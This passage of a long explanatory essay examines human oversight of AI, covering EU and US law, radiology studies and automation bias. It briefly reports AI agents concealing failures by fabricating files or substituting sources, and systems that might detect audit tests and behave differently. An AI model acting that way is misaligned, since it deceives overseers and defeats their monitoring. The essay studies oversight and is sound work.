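Contributors can also negotiate credit and control together. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024) sets out terms for an AI dataset of choral singing. A single agreement covers credit, compensation, permitted uses, types of user and data security. Solo singers, whose individual voices the dataset captures, can authorise an intermediary to exercise data rights on behalf of the group. These terms give the singers some control over who may use their voices and for what, but not over each piece of music a model produces.

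### Two other ways to draw the loop

Natarajan and colleagues think that systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" are often better described as "AI-in-the-loop", because a person makes the decisions. The usual label fits a video recommender, where a person may correct bad suggestions but the AI decides what to show. "AI-in-the-loop" fits the case of a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, after which an AI system flags the patient's diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. She may answer that the patient is in acute pain and relief matters more, or she may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. She decides either way, and she would be treating the patient even if the AI did not exist.

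*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) drew an earlier distinction that is close to Zanzotto's two ways of keeping people involved. It contrasted AI in the loop of human intelligence, as when predictions from CT scans help a physician decide, with human intelligence in the loop of AI, which mostly means people training models. For Dellermann and colleagues, however, the aim of human teaching is to make the AI more effective, whereas Zanzotto asks what the teachers should get in return.

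Developers usually judge a human-in-the-loop system by the accuracy of its model. Natarajan and colleagues want them to judge an AI-in-the-loop system by its effects on people, such as patients' health, and to ask first whether the task needs AI.

The distinction also shows that a person can have the final say without controlling the process. A radiologist who reads a scan herself and then consults the machine is in control. If she instead receives a finished report to approve, she can still reject it, but she starts from the machine's reading of the scan.

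Designers have begun to choose between AI-in-the-loop and human-in-the-loop systems. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes an AI-in-the-loop system for planning officials, in which the expert stays in control because the decisions have legal and social consequences. By contrast, *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for AI-centred systems with human oversight, meant to provide controlled automation with safeguards. Natarajan and colleagues would accept either, depending on the task. They think automation suits well-defined tasks, such as identifying drug interactions, but that these are often part of broader tasks, such as general diagnosis, where a human should be in charge.

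Rahwan sums up "society-in-the-loop" as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract, in which the people a system affects agree on the terms on which it runs. A pilot who watches an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares. But software that controls millions of driverless cars has to trade the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians, and no operator has the standing to settle that for everybody. Rahwan argues that society has to agree on such trade-offs and on how to distribute the benefits and burdens.

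Setting up the scan reader involves a decision of this kind. The hospital can set it to flag more faint shadows, which would catch more bleeds but also send more healthy people for further tests. A radiologist who makes the final decision on one scan doesn't choose that setting. Whether earlier radiologists and patients should share the revenue is also a question about who receives which benefits, so credit for data could be one term of Rahwan's contract. Zanzotto's proposal needs some such agreement anyway, because he thinks society may have to force companies to pay.

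Rahwan compares this loop to public feedback on legislation, which is much slower than feedback on individual decisions. Such feedback could change the hospital's policy but would not help the man with the bleed that evening. Rahwan sees merit in the journalist Walter Lippmann's objection that nobody can be fully informed about every policy question, but he replies that experts can't dictate a society's values on their own. He imagines professional auditors feeding systems test cases to check that they keep to the agreed terms. A system might detect the test and behave differently, as cars with "defeat devices" did in emissions tests, so he wants monitoring to continue in real use.

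The public also needs a way to express its values. Rahwan and his co-authors built a survey tool about moral dilemmas for driverless cars, which had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017. Regulators and carmakers can learn from those answers but don't have to follow them, so participants supplied data about their values without gaining a vote on how the cars would drive.

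## What does the law require of a human final say?

A legislature may want people to make certain decisions even if it doubts that they decide better than machines. Two common reasons for giving a person the last word are that someone should answer for the decision and that the person it affects should get a hearing. Both reasons would still apply if experiments showed that reviewers catch few errors.

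### Why want a person at all?

Even if the bank's model makes fewer mistakes about repayment than its loan officers do, a customer who is refused a loan may want to know who decided and to demand reasons from that person. The bank can answer as a company, but if nobody there judged her case, it can defend only its choice to use the model.

She may also want to tell someone who could decide differently that, for example, she missed three payments because she was in hospital. The bank might respond by giving the model data on hospital stays. That might improve the model's predictions, but she still wouldn't have had a hearing.

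Neither reason matters much if the person making the final decision has no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) notes that people are typically morally responsible for an outcome only if their actions lead to it and they understand the situation well enough. In its drone-crash experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings are about how people see their own part, which may differ from how responsible they are. Still, an employer who puts someone in that position may get little more than a name on the form.

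### Four conditions for a real last word

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. They focus mainly on reducing risk, but they consider their definition broad enough for many other roles around an AI system, so it can also apply to a loan officer who makes the final decision.

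The officer needs causal power, meaning that she can change the outcome. How much power a person needs depends on the job. Someone working with a factory robot might need a stop button, while someone checking a tool that assesses university applicants may only need to disregard its output and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a reviewer's action that the workplace ignores by default. An option can be unattractive and still give her causal power. If overruling the model means an awkward talk with her manager, the officer can still do it, although she may rarely choose to.

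She also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to decide well. She should know what the system is doing, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but if the bank shows her only a score and a red light, she can't discover that the missed payments date from a hospital stay.

Self-control means the person with the final say can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. People lose self-control when they are badly short of sleep, or when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Acting quickly doesn't by itself rule out self-control, since Sterz and colleagues count a worker who hits the stop button by reflex as self-controlled.

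Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she has to want to do the job properly. A racist reviewer of university applications could use his power to push down applicants of colour. In a milder case, a personnel manager may have competing duties to invite the most promising candidates and to correct unfairness in the tool that ranks them. A reviewer who must file a report after every override may also let a wrong result stand if he can't think of a good explanation.

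Time pressure can damage more than one of these at once. If the officer has a few seconds per case, she may not learn what she needs to know, and she may not manage to use an override that is available only for an instant.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An officer who lacks any of these three conditions isn't morally responsible for a refusal she signs, so her signature doesn't give her employer somebody to answer for the decision.

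She may get the blame anyway, because the law has its own rules for assigning responsibility. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, Khan (2026) describes this using the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Workers absorb the responsibility for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

The four conditions are less useful for ensuring that the applicant gets a hearing. An officer could meet all of them and still refuse the loan without speaking to the applicant. A legislature that wants the applicant to be heard has to require that separately.

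### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of a loan is a standard example. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

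In those cases the applicant gets only an appeal, and nobody has final decision power over the refusal.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole. If a loan officer signs every refusal, the bank can claim that a human decided. The applicant then has no right under Article 22 to be heard or to contest the result, so a meaningless signature could leave her worse off than no signature. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 are meant to prevent this by ruling out token involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover causal power and most of epistemic access, but a tired officer with a quota could have both and still might not review each case properly.

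In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU considered another way to avoid the law's requirements. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the information behind her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only passed on information and its customers made the decisions.

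The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's step as a decision would leave a gap in people's legal protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the bank couldn't explain a score whose workings it didn't know.

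The case was about an outside agency, so it didn't settle how far the same reasoning applies to a score that a bank calculates for itself. But under that reasoning, how much the bank relies on the score matters more than who signs the letter. A bank whose officers follow the model 99 times in 100 might struggle to show that they are deciding anything. That rate alone wouldn't prove that they aren't, since a careful officer would often agree with a good model. A court would have to ask what the officers saw, how long they had, and what happened when one of them disagreed. A cursory signature should fail that inquiry, though an applicant who knows only that the bank refused her would find it hard to start one.

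In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of cases in which companies may automate decisions. They could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Member states have been more cautious. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. A later draft from the Council of the EU, dated 21 May 2026, amended the article again but kept it as a right, along with human intervention and the chance to respond and to contest the decision.

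The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, in The Brussels Times, reports that negotiations were to start once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Unless the negotiations produce a new law, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

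### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the design of the system. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop them, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively and so prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

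- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

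Sterz and colleagues tested a near-final text of the Act against their own conditions. They match epistemic access to the requirements on understanding the system and interpreting its output, and both causal power and self-control to the requirements on overriding and stopping it. The match with self-control is weaker than they suggest, because a stop button doesn't help someone who is no longer paying attention.

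Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act, which regulates actions rather than motives. Sterz and colleagues point out that its heavy penalties encourage compliance, but those penalties are aimed at organisations, and an overseer whose manager wants quick approvals may have different incentives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely, which is plausible but hard to write into a statute.

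The list in Article 14 is also uneven. A stop button is specific, whereas understanding a system's limitations could mean almost anything. Automation bias is the only psychological problem listed, although exhaustion can be just as damaging. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list never mentions the system's input. A loan officer might interpret a score correctly but miss that the bank had entered last year's income. Technical standards may supply more detail, but following them only creates a presumption of compliance, so courts will still have to decide what "effective" means.

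Article 14 requires that people be able to override a result, but it doesn't generally require them to review or sign off on each one. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for some police and border uses. A bank, by contrast, might comply without reviewing individual loans if it monitored the system well enough for the risks involved. If it relied on sign-off instead, an officer who approved cases without examining them would fall short of "effective" oversight, and a regulator couldn't tell this from the signatures alone.

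Banks do not have to comply yet either. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 27 July as the date of entry into force in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

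The Commission had wanted to make the new start date conditional. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported during the negotiations that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, which would probably apply to the hospital's scan reader, as a medical device. The postponement leaves the basic requirement for effective oversight in place.

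### Four kinds of American bill

US lawmakers are writing rules sector by sector, mostly in the states. Khan, who tracks this legislation, found bills that call for "oversight", "involvement", "review" or "meaningful review", and sorted them into four types. The table gives an example of each type and its status on 5 August 2026, when she published.

| Type | Example | Status in August 2026 | Would a cursory signature do? |
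|---|---|---|---|
| Simple review | Virginia HB 1642: no critical criminal justice decision by AI without "human involvement" | Law, passed in 2025 | Probably |
| Worker in command | California SB 1011: workers in critical infrastructure get "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model | Bill | Yes, if the worker chooses not to override |
| Independent evaluation | California SB 947: a human reviewer must compile separate evidence before an employer hires, fires or promotes on an algorithm's recommendation | Bill | No |
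| Reserved tasks | Texas SB 815: no use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits | Law, passed in 2025 | No, if an algorithm produced the denial |

A Virginia judge can reject a risk score and usually has a file to check it against, but that power and information come from the judge's office and the court's procedures. A bare duty of "human involvement" adds little to them. Other simple-review rules are weaker. Kentucky's 2025 public-sector law makes human review depend on the level of risk or the use, and some bills only require companies to report whether a human takes part. Under other bills, any human review of, for example, a healthcare document exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI. Khan warns that even a cursory review can then become an "escape clause". A business subject to such a rule would have a reason to collect reviewers' signatures but no reason to make sure the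 reviews were careful.

A 2026 Washington law went a little further by requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. A physician is more likely than a clerk to recognise a bad denial, but she also needs time to read the file, and requiring a review does not by itself give her that time.

Worker-in-command bills give workers strong causal power. The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would let healthcare workers override a clinical decision support system when they judge this to be in the patient's best interest. But a nurse could still accept a recommendation without reading it, and her employer may prefer that she does. An earlier version of California's SB 1011 would have addressed this by prohibiting companies from designing systems, or setting performance metrics, that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations.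 Of all the American provisions described here, this one did the most to protect self-control and fitting intentions, but the later version of the bill omits it.

Another California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This is fair to a nurse who had no time and no information, and it would keep her out of the moral crumple zone. It is harder to justify for a nurse who had the power, information and time to stop an obvious mistake. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she and her employer would both be responsible, so protecting her completely would weaken one of the reasons for having a human there.

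Independent evaluation improves epistemic access the most. Under SB 947, a manager could not dismiss someone simply by endorsing the software's recommendation, but would have to corroborate it with evidence gathered separately. The order of work also matters, because people who see a machine's score first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the output only after they have reached their own judgment.

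A similar bill in Washington, SB 5956, would bar schools from disciplining students based on algorithmic predictions unless there is an independent human investigation that considers the context. A school that investigates properly will presumably ask the student what happened, so this bill comes closer than the others to guaranteeing a hearing.

Reserving tasks for humans is a different kind of protection, since it keeps AI from making certain decisions at all. A Rhode Island law passed in 2026 allows AI to support mental healthcare but not to replace therapeutic functions. An Illinois bill on nursing, SB 3702, lists tasks that AI may not perform, including nursing assessments, care plans, triage and decisions to discharge a patient. Such rules determine who makes a decision but don't ensure that it is made well. In Texas, an insurance reviewer with two minutes per claim can satisfy the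 ban on algorithmic denials as easily as one with an hour. The ban covers only denials, so insurers can presumably still let software approve claims, and few patients would want to contest an approval.

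## Does a human final say make decisions better?

A bank or hospital may have to give a person the final say regardless of how this affects accuracy. Whether this improves its decisions depends on what they are compared with.

### Better than whom?

The broadest recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments in which people work with AI. It expresses each result as g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of performance within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons, a medium-sized effect by convention. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. If performance follows a bell curve, the average pair would score at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's results.

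The gain of 0.53 is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to give its radiologists an AI tool. A hospital that already has a tool and is deciding whether to have a radiologist oversee it needs to know how the pair compares with the tool alone. An earlier meta-analysis by the same team comes closer to answering this. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI, and found that the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by an average of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that this average combines opposite results. The pair beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

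A plausible reason is that a reviewer improves on a machine only by spotting its mistakes, and someone who is worse at the task is often worse at spotting them.

The type of task also mattered. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the pairs in Vaccaro and colleagues' data showed a loss on decisions but a gain on creating content, and the overall loss disappeared in an analysis of only the studies from 2022 and 2023. This might have meant that people were learning to work with AI. The 2026 update gives little support for that idea, since its estimated loss is larger, although the two estimates' margins of error overlap.

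Results vary so much between experiments that a hospital can't use an average to predict what will happen with its own scan reader. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, for example, the AI made 43 errors in looking for blood clots in the lungs across three centres and the radiologists made 29, but radiologists using the AI made only 7. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, while the radiologists more often missed a clot, so each could make up for the other's mistakes.

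AI systems are also becoming harder to improve on. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model diagnosed real emergency patients from their records better than two experienced physicians. The study didn't test a doctor reviewing the model's diagnoses, and the model used only text, whereas doctors also see and hear their patients. Still, if such results hold up in practice, more reviewers will oversee AI that performs better than they do, the situation in which Vaccaro and colleagues found losses.

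Ben Green and Yiling Chen had found a similar problem in their 2019 paper *Disparate Interactions*. They asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants released before trial would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones, so the humans introduced a bias of their own. The participants weren't judges and nobody's freedom depended on their answers, which limits what the experiment can show about courts.

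### The radiologists who disagreed 2 per cent of the time

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports a more encouraging figure. Radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 per cent of more than 32,000 scans, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were right.

The figure comes from a study by researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital system, in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Respiratory Therapy reports that they analysed 32,501 scans for clots in the lungs, taken over 18 months. The radiologists and the tool, made by Aidoc, agreed on 97.8 per cent of the scans, leaving roughly 715 disagreements. According to DOTmed, specialist chest radiologists reviewed every disagreement and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7 per cent.

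In 483 cases, about two thirds of the disagreements, a radiologist found a clot that the tool missed. A hospital that relied on the tool alone would have missed 15 per cent of all the confirmed clots.

The tool flagged suspected clots to help radiologists decide which scans were urgent, and the radiologists read the scans themselves, so "overrode" is a misleading word here. The study is therefore good evidence for having a radiologist read each scan, but much weaker evidence for having one approve a finished report, which is what many people imagine a human in the loop does.

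The verdicts also seem to depend on how the disagreements were adjudicated. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that in an earlier conference presentation of the study, the tool was judged right in 23 per cent of disagreements, about twice the published share.

Even if the nine-in-ten figure is correct, it doesn't show that the reviewers were careful. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer changes 20 results, 18 of them correctly. She has missed two errors and introduced two, so four wrong reports go out. Now suppose a worse tool gets 100 scans wrong, and a reviewer who approves almost everything also changes 20 results, again 18 of them correctly. That leaves 84 wrong reports. Both reviewers override the machine 2 per cent of the time and are right in nine out of ten overrides, but the first catches 90 per cent of the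 machine's errors and the second catches 18 per cent.

The override rate equals *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of its correct results that she changes. We can't work out all three from the override rate alone. Even if we also know how often her overrides are right, we have only two equations for three unknowns.

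To work out *c*, someone has to check cases where the reviewer and the machine agreed. Northwell's specialists reviewed the disagreements, and a clot that both the tool and the radiologist missed would count as an agreement. There may have been very few such clots, but reviewing disagreements can't show how many.

Other studies show how much the right override rate depends on the tool. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one difference in 84 per cent of them. An experienced chest radiologist sided with the original report in all but two cases, so a radiologist using that tool well would have overridden it often.

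By contrast, *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* found that radiologists missed 60 lung clots among 3,316 patients, while the AI missed 23. The radiologists also raised more false alarms. By those counts, the AI was right in roughly 70 of the 95 disagreements, almost the reverse of Northwell's result for the same condition.

Whether a human final say helps also depends on the reviewer's skill. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, found that the AI was right in 55 per cent of its disagreements with consultants and 67 per cent of its disagreements with junior doctors. A hospital that encouraged all its doctors to override the AI more often could easily make its junior doctors' results worse.

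### Learning to trust or ceasing to check?

Override rates also change as people get used to a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a large hospital system who read more than 117,000 scans for lung clots before and after an AI tool arrived. Radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of the clots the tool flagged in its first year and about 12 per cent by the second. The median radiologist went from rejecting about a fifth to rejecting none.

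The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations and a third, that agreeing with the tool may protect a radiologist from liability. They can't tell which is correct because they didn't have an independent diagnosis for each scan.

Patients' death rates hardly changed after the tool arrived, which is reassuring. But radiologists rejected a flagged clot in only 1.7 per cent of all scans, so even if those decisions became much worse, overall mortality might not change noticeably.

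The records of how radiologists used the software are no clearer. Those who hovered over about a quarter of the tool's alerts to see the image behind them agreed with 91 per cent of the clots it flagged. Agreement was 81 per cent both among those who looked at very few alerts and among those who looked at nearly half. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the tool and the second was checking it carefully, so the same agreement rate may reflect opposite habits.

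Follow-up scans do not settle whether the radiologist or the tool was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the tool's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, radiologist and tool agreed in 54 per cent of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot by then.

An experiment could separate learning from passivity. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes randomly assigning some people to use an algorithm throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. If doctors who never use a tool make 80 correct decisions in 100, and doctors using it for the first time make 86, the immediate effect is a gain of 6. If doctors who have used it for a year make 83, the habituation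 effect is a loss of 3, and the overall gain shrinks to 3. If these experienced users make 77 correct decisions when the tool is unavailable, that is 3 fewer than doctors who never used it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. A trial that measures only the first few sessions could make a tool look better than it will be in a year, or worse if its users are still learning when to trust it.

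Organisations that can't run such a trial could ask an independent expert to check a random sample of decisions, including those on which reviewer and machine agreed. They could also plant known errors among the machine's results, a method that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people supervising AI agents. If a radiologist overrides the tool less each year but still catches the planted errors, she has probably learned when to trust it, but if she starts missing them, she is approving its results passively.

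### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias has the clearest experimental support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The World Economic Forum article cites a review that estimated a smaller effect, with wrong machine advice raising the number of wrong human decisions by about a quarter.

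A better AI can make human reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

But people sometimes trust machines too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A warning about automation bias would probably have made those radiologists less accurate.

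Anchoring is a slightly different problem, in which a person who sees the machine's answer before forming her own tends to start from it, even if she doesn't particularly trust the machine. Fogliato and colleagues measured the effect of order in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

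Reviewers can also lose the skill they need for reviewing. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as the machine does more, but still have to take over in the most difficult cases. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of it at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, this looks like a negative skilling effect. The doctors weren't randomly assigned, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

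Approval fatigue sets in when someone has to approve so many things that she stops paying attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues cite several accounts of this among people using AI agents but give no measured rate. The nearest figure is an estimate from Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, who says in El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* that doctors ignore warnings from rule-based software about half the time. Those doctors are dismissing a machine's advice instead of accepting it, but the cause may be similar, since in both cases the tired person chooses whatever lets the work continue.

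In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Supervising an agent

These problems may be more serious for people supervising AI agents. A radiologist reviews one result at a time and knows roughly what a wrong one looks like. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a company's customer files may have to approve a plan and then dozens of steps, any of which might delete something important. That person is probably also doing other work at the same time.

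Mitchell and colleagues argue that such a user can't realistically keep up. The agent produces its reasoning, plans and actions faster than she can read them, and spreads them across different parts of the system. Its account of what it did may also be wrong. In studies they cite, agents concealed failures by replacing unavailable sources or fabricating files. Experienced software developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its stated plan or assuming code was correct because it passed automated tests.

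Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which poor supervision makes future agents harder to supervise, though they don't report having observed it. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more such summaries, which will get still more approvals.

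Their main claim is that overseeing AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. The evidence they collect makes this plausible, but much of it is about people using AI for tasks such as essay writing, rather than supervising agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled experiments with mostly artificial tasks. This leaves little basis for estimating how often people at work catch an agent's mistakes.

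There are good reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as easily as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues, responding to that comparison, argue that people evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions, often in the middle of a long plan. Agents are also changing faster than researchers can study their effects. Neither reason shows how much oversight ability people will lose.

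### Who benefits from a weak reviewer?

An ineffective reviewer can do harm beyond the errors she misses. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argued that they assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people mostly can't. A government agency can then answer concerns about a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to its human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm, and can shift responsibility to its front-line staff.

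Green proposes placing the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

The newer evidence supports part of Green's argument. Reviewers often do worse than a good machine would alone, and organisations rarely measure how many errors their reviewers catch. But human review can work, as Northwell's radiologists showed when they found hundreds of clots that the tool had missed. Green's argument applies best where an agency relies on reviewers it has never tested. Removing those reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because the algorithm would still be flawed.

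Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when something goes wrong and so protecting the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes and received much of the public blame, although the automation had left them in a confusing situation and had given them few chances to practice flying by hand in such conditions.

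A hospital could likewise justify introducing the tool partly on the grounds that a radiologist would be involved. If she was rushed and missed a bleed, the hospital could then discipline her instead of changing the tool or how it uses it.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer is the remedy with the most direct experimental support. The veterinary study tested it, and so did a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people, which also tested other ways of making users think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Together, these measures reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the AI's suggestions did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which may discourage companies from adopting them.

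The remedy also reduces accuracy when the machine is better than the reviewer, because it makes the reviewer less likely to follow good advice. A hospital might use it only for types of scan on which its radiologists outperform the tool, or for cases in which the tool is known to be unreliable.

Some indirect evidence supports lighter caseloads. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the mammograms first. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, and the programme found 29 per cent more cancers with no increase in false alarms. But the trial can't show that the lighter load caused the improvement, since the AI was also helping to find cancers. The trial also complicates the case for having people judge first, because the AI went first and the results still improved.

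An organisation can introduce AI and still give each reviewer more cases. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the average number of lung-clot scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. Changes in staffing may explain part of the increase, and ten such scans a month are unlikely to exhaust a radiologist.

Logging overrides is already possible in ordinary practice. Northwell's researchers recommended a quality oversight process for disagreements because the tool was sometimes right when the radiologist was wrong. With such a log, reviewers can see whether a tool keeps missing the same kind of clot, or whether one doctor keeps rejecting correct results. Neither Northwell's researchers nor Mitchell and colleagues tested whether keeping a log improves later decisions.

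A log that contains only overrides would also miss passive approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest recording how long each review takes and whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes are high. If review times fall while the approval rate stays steady, that may be a sign of passive approval, although experienced reviewers also get faster. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may change their behaviour to meet the measure. A loan officer who knows that her manager expects a 5 per cent override rate can reach it by changing the decision in a few harmless cases.

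Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular practice without AI, breaks, moving people between tasks, and separating the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits when the machine's output is approved. They expect several measures to work better together than any one alone, but they haven't tested the combination. Planting errors would be a practical test. Before relying on reviewers to make the algorithm safe, an agency could give one group its usual caseload and another a lighter one, plant the same errors in both groups' cases, and compare how many each group caught.

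## Are the people behind the data owed payment?

A reviewer who catches all of an AI system's mistakes still does nothing for the people whose data was used to train it. Zanzotto thinks companies owe those people money, and others reached a similar conclusion before him.

### The people inside the machine

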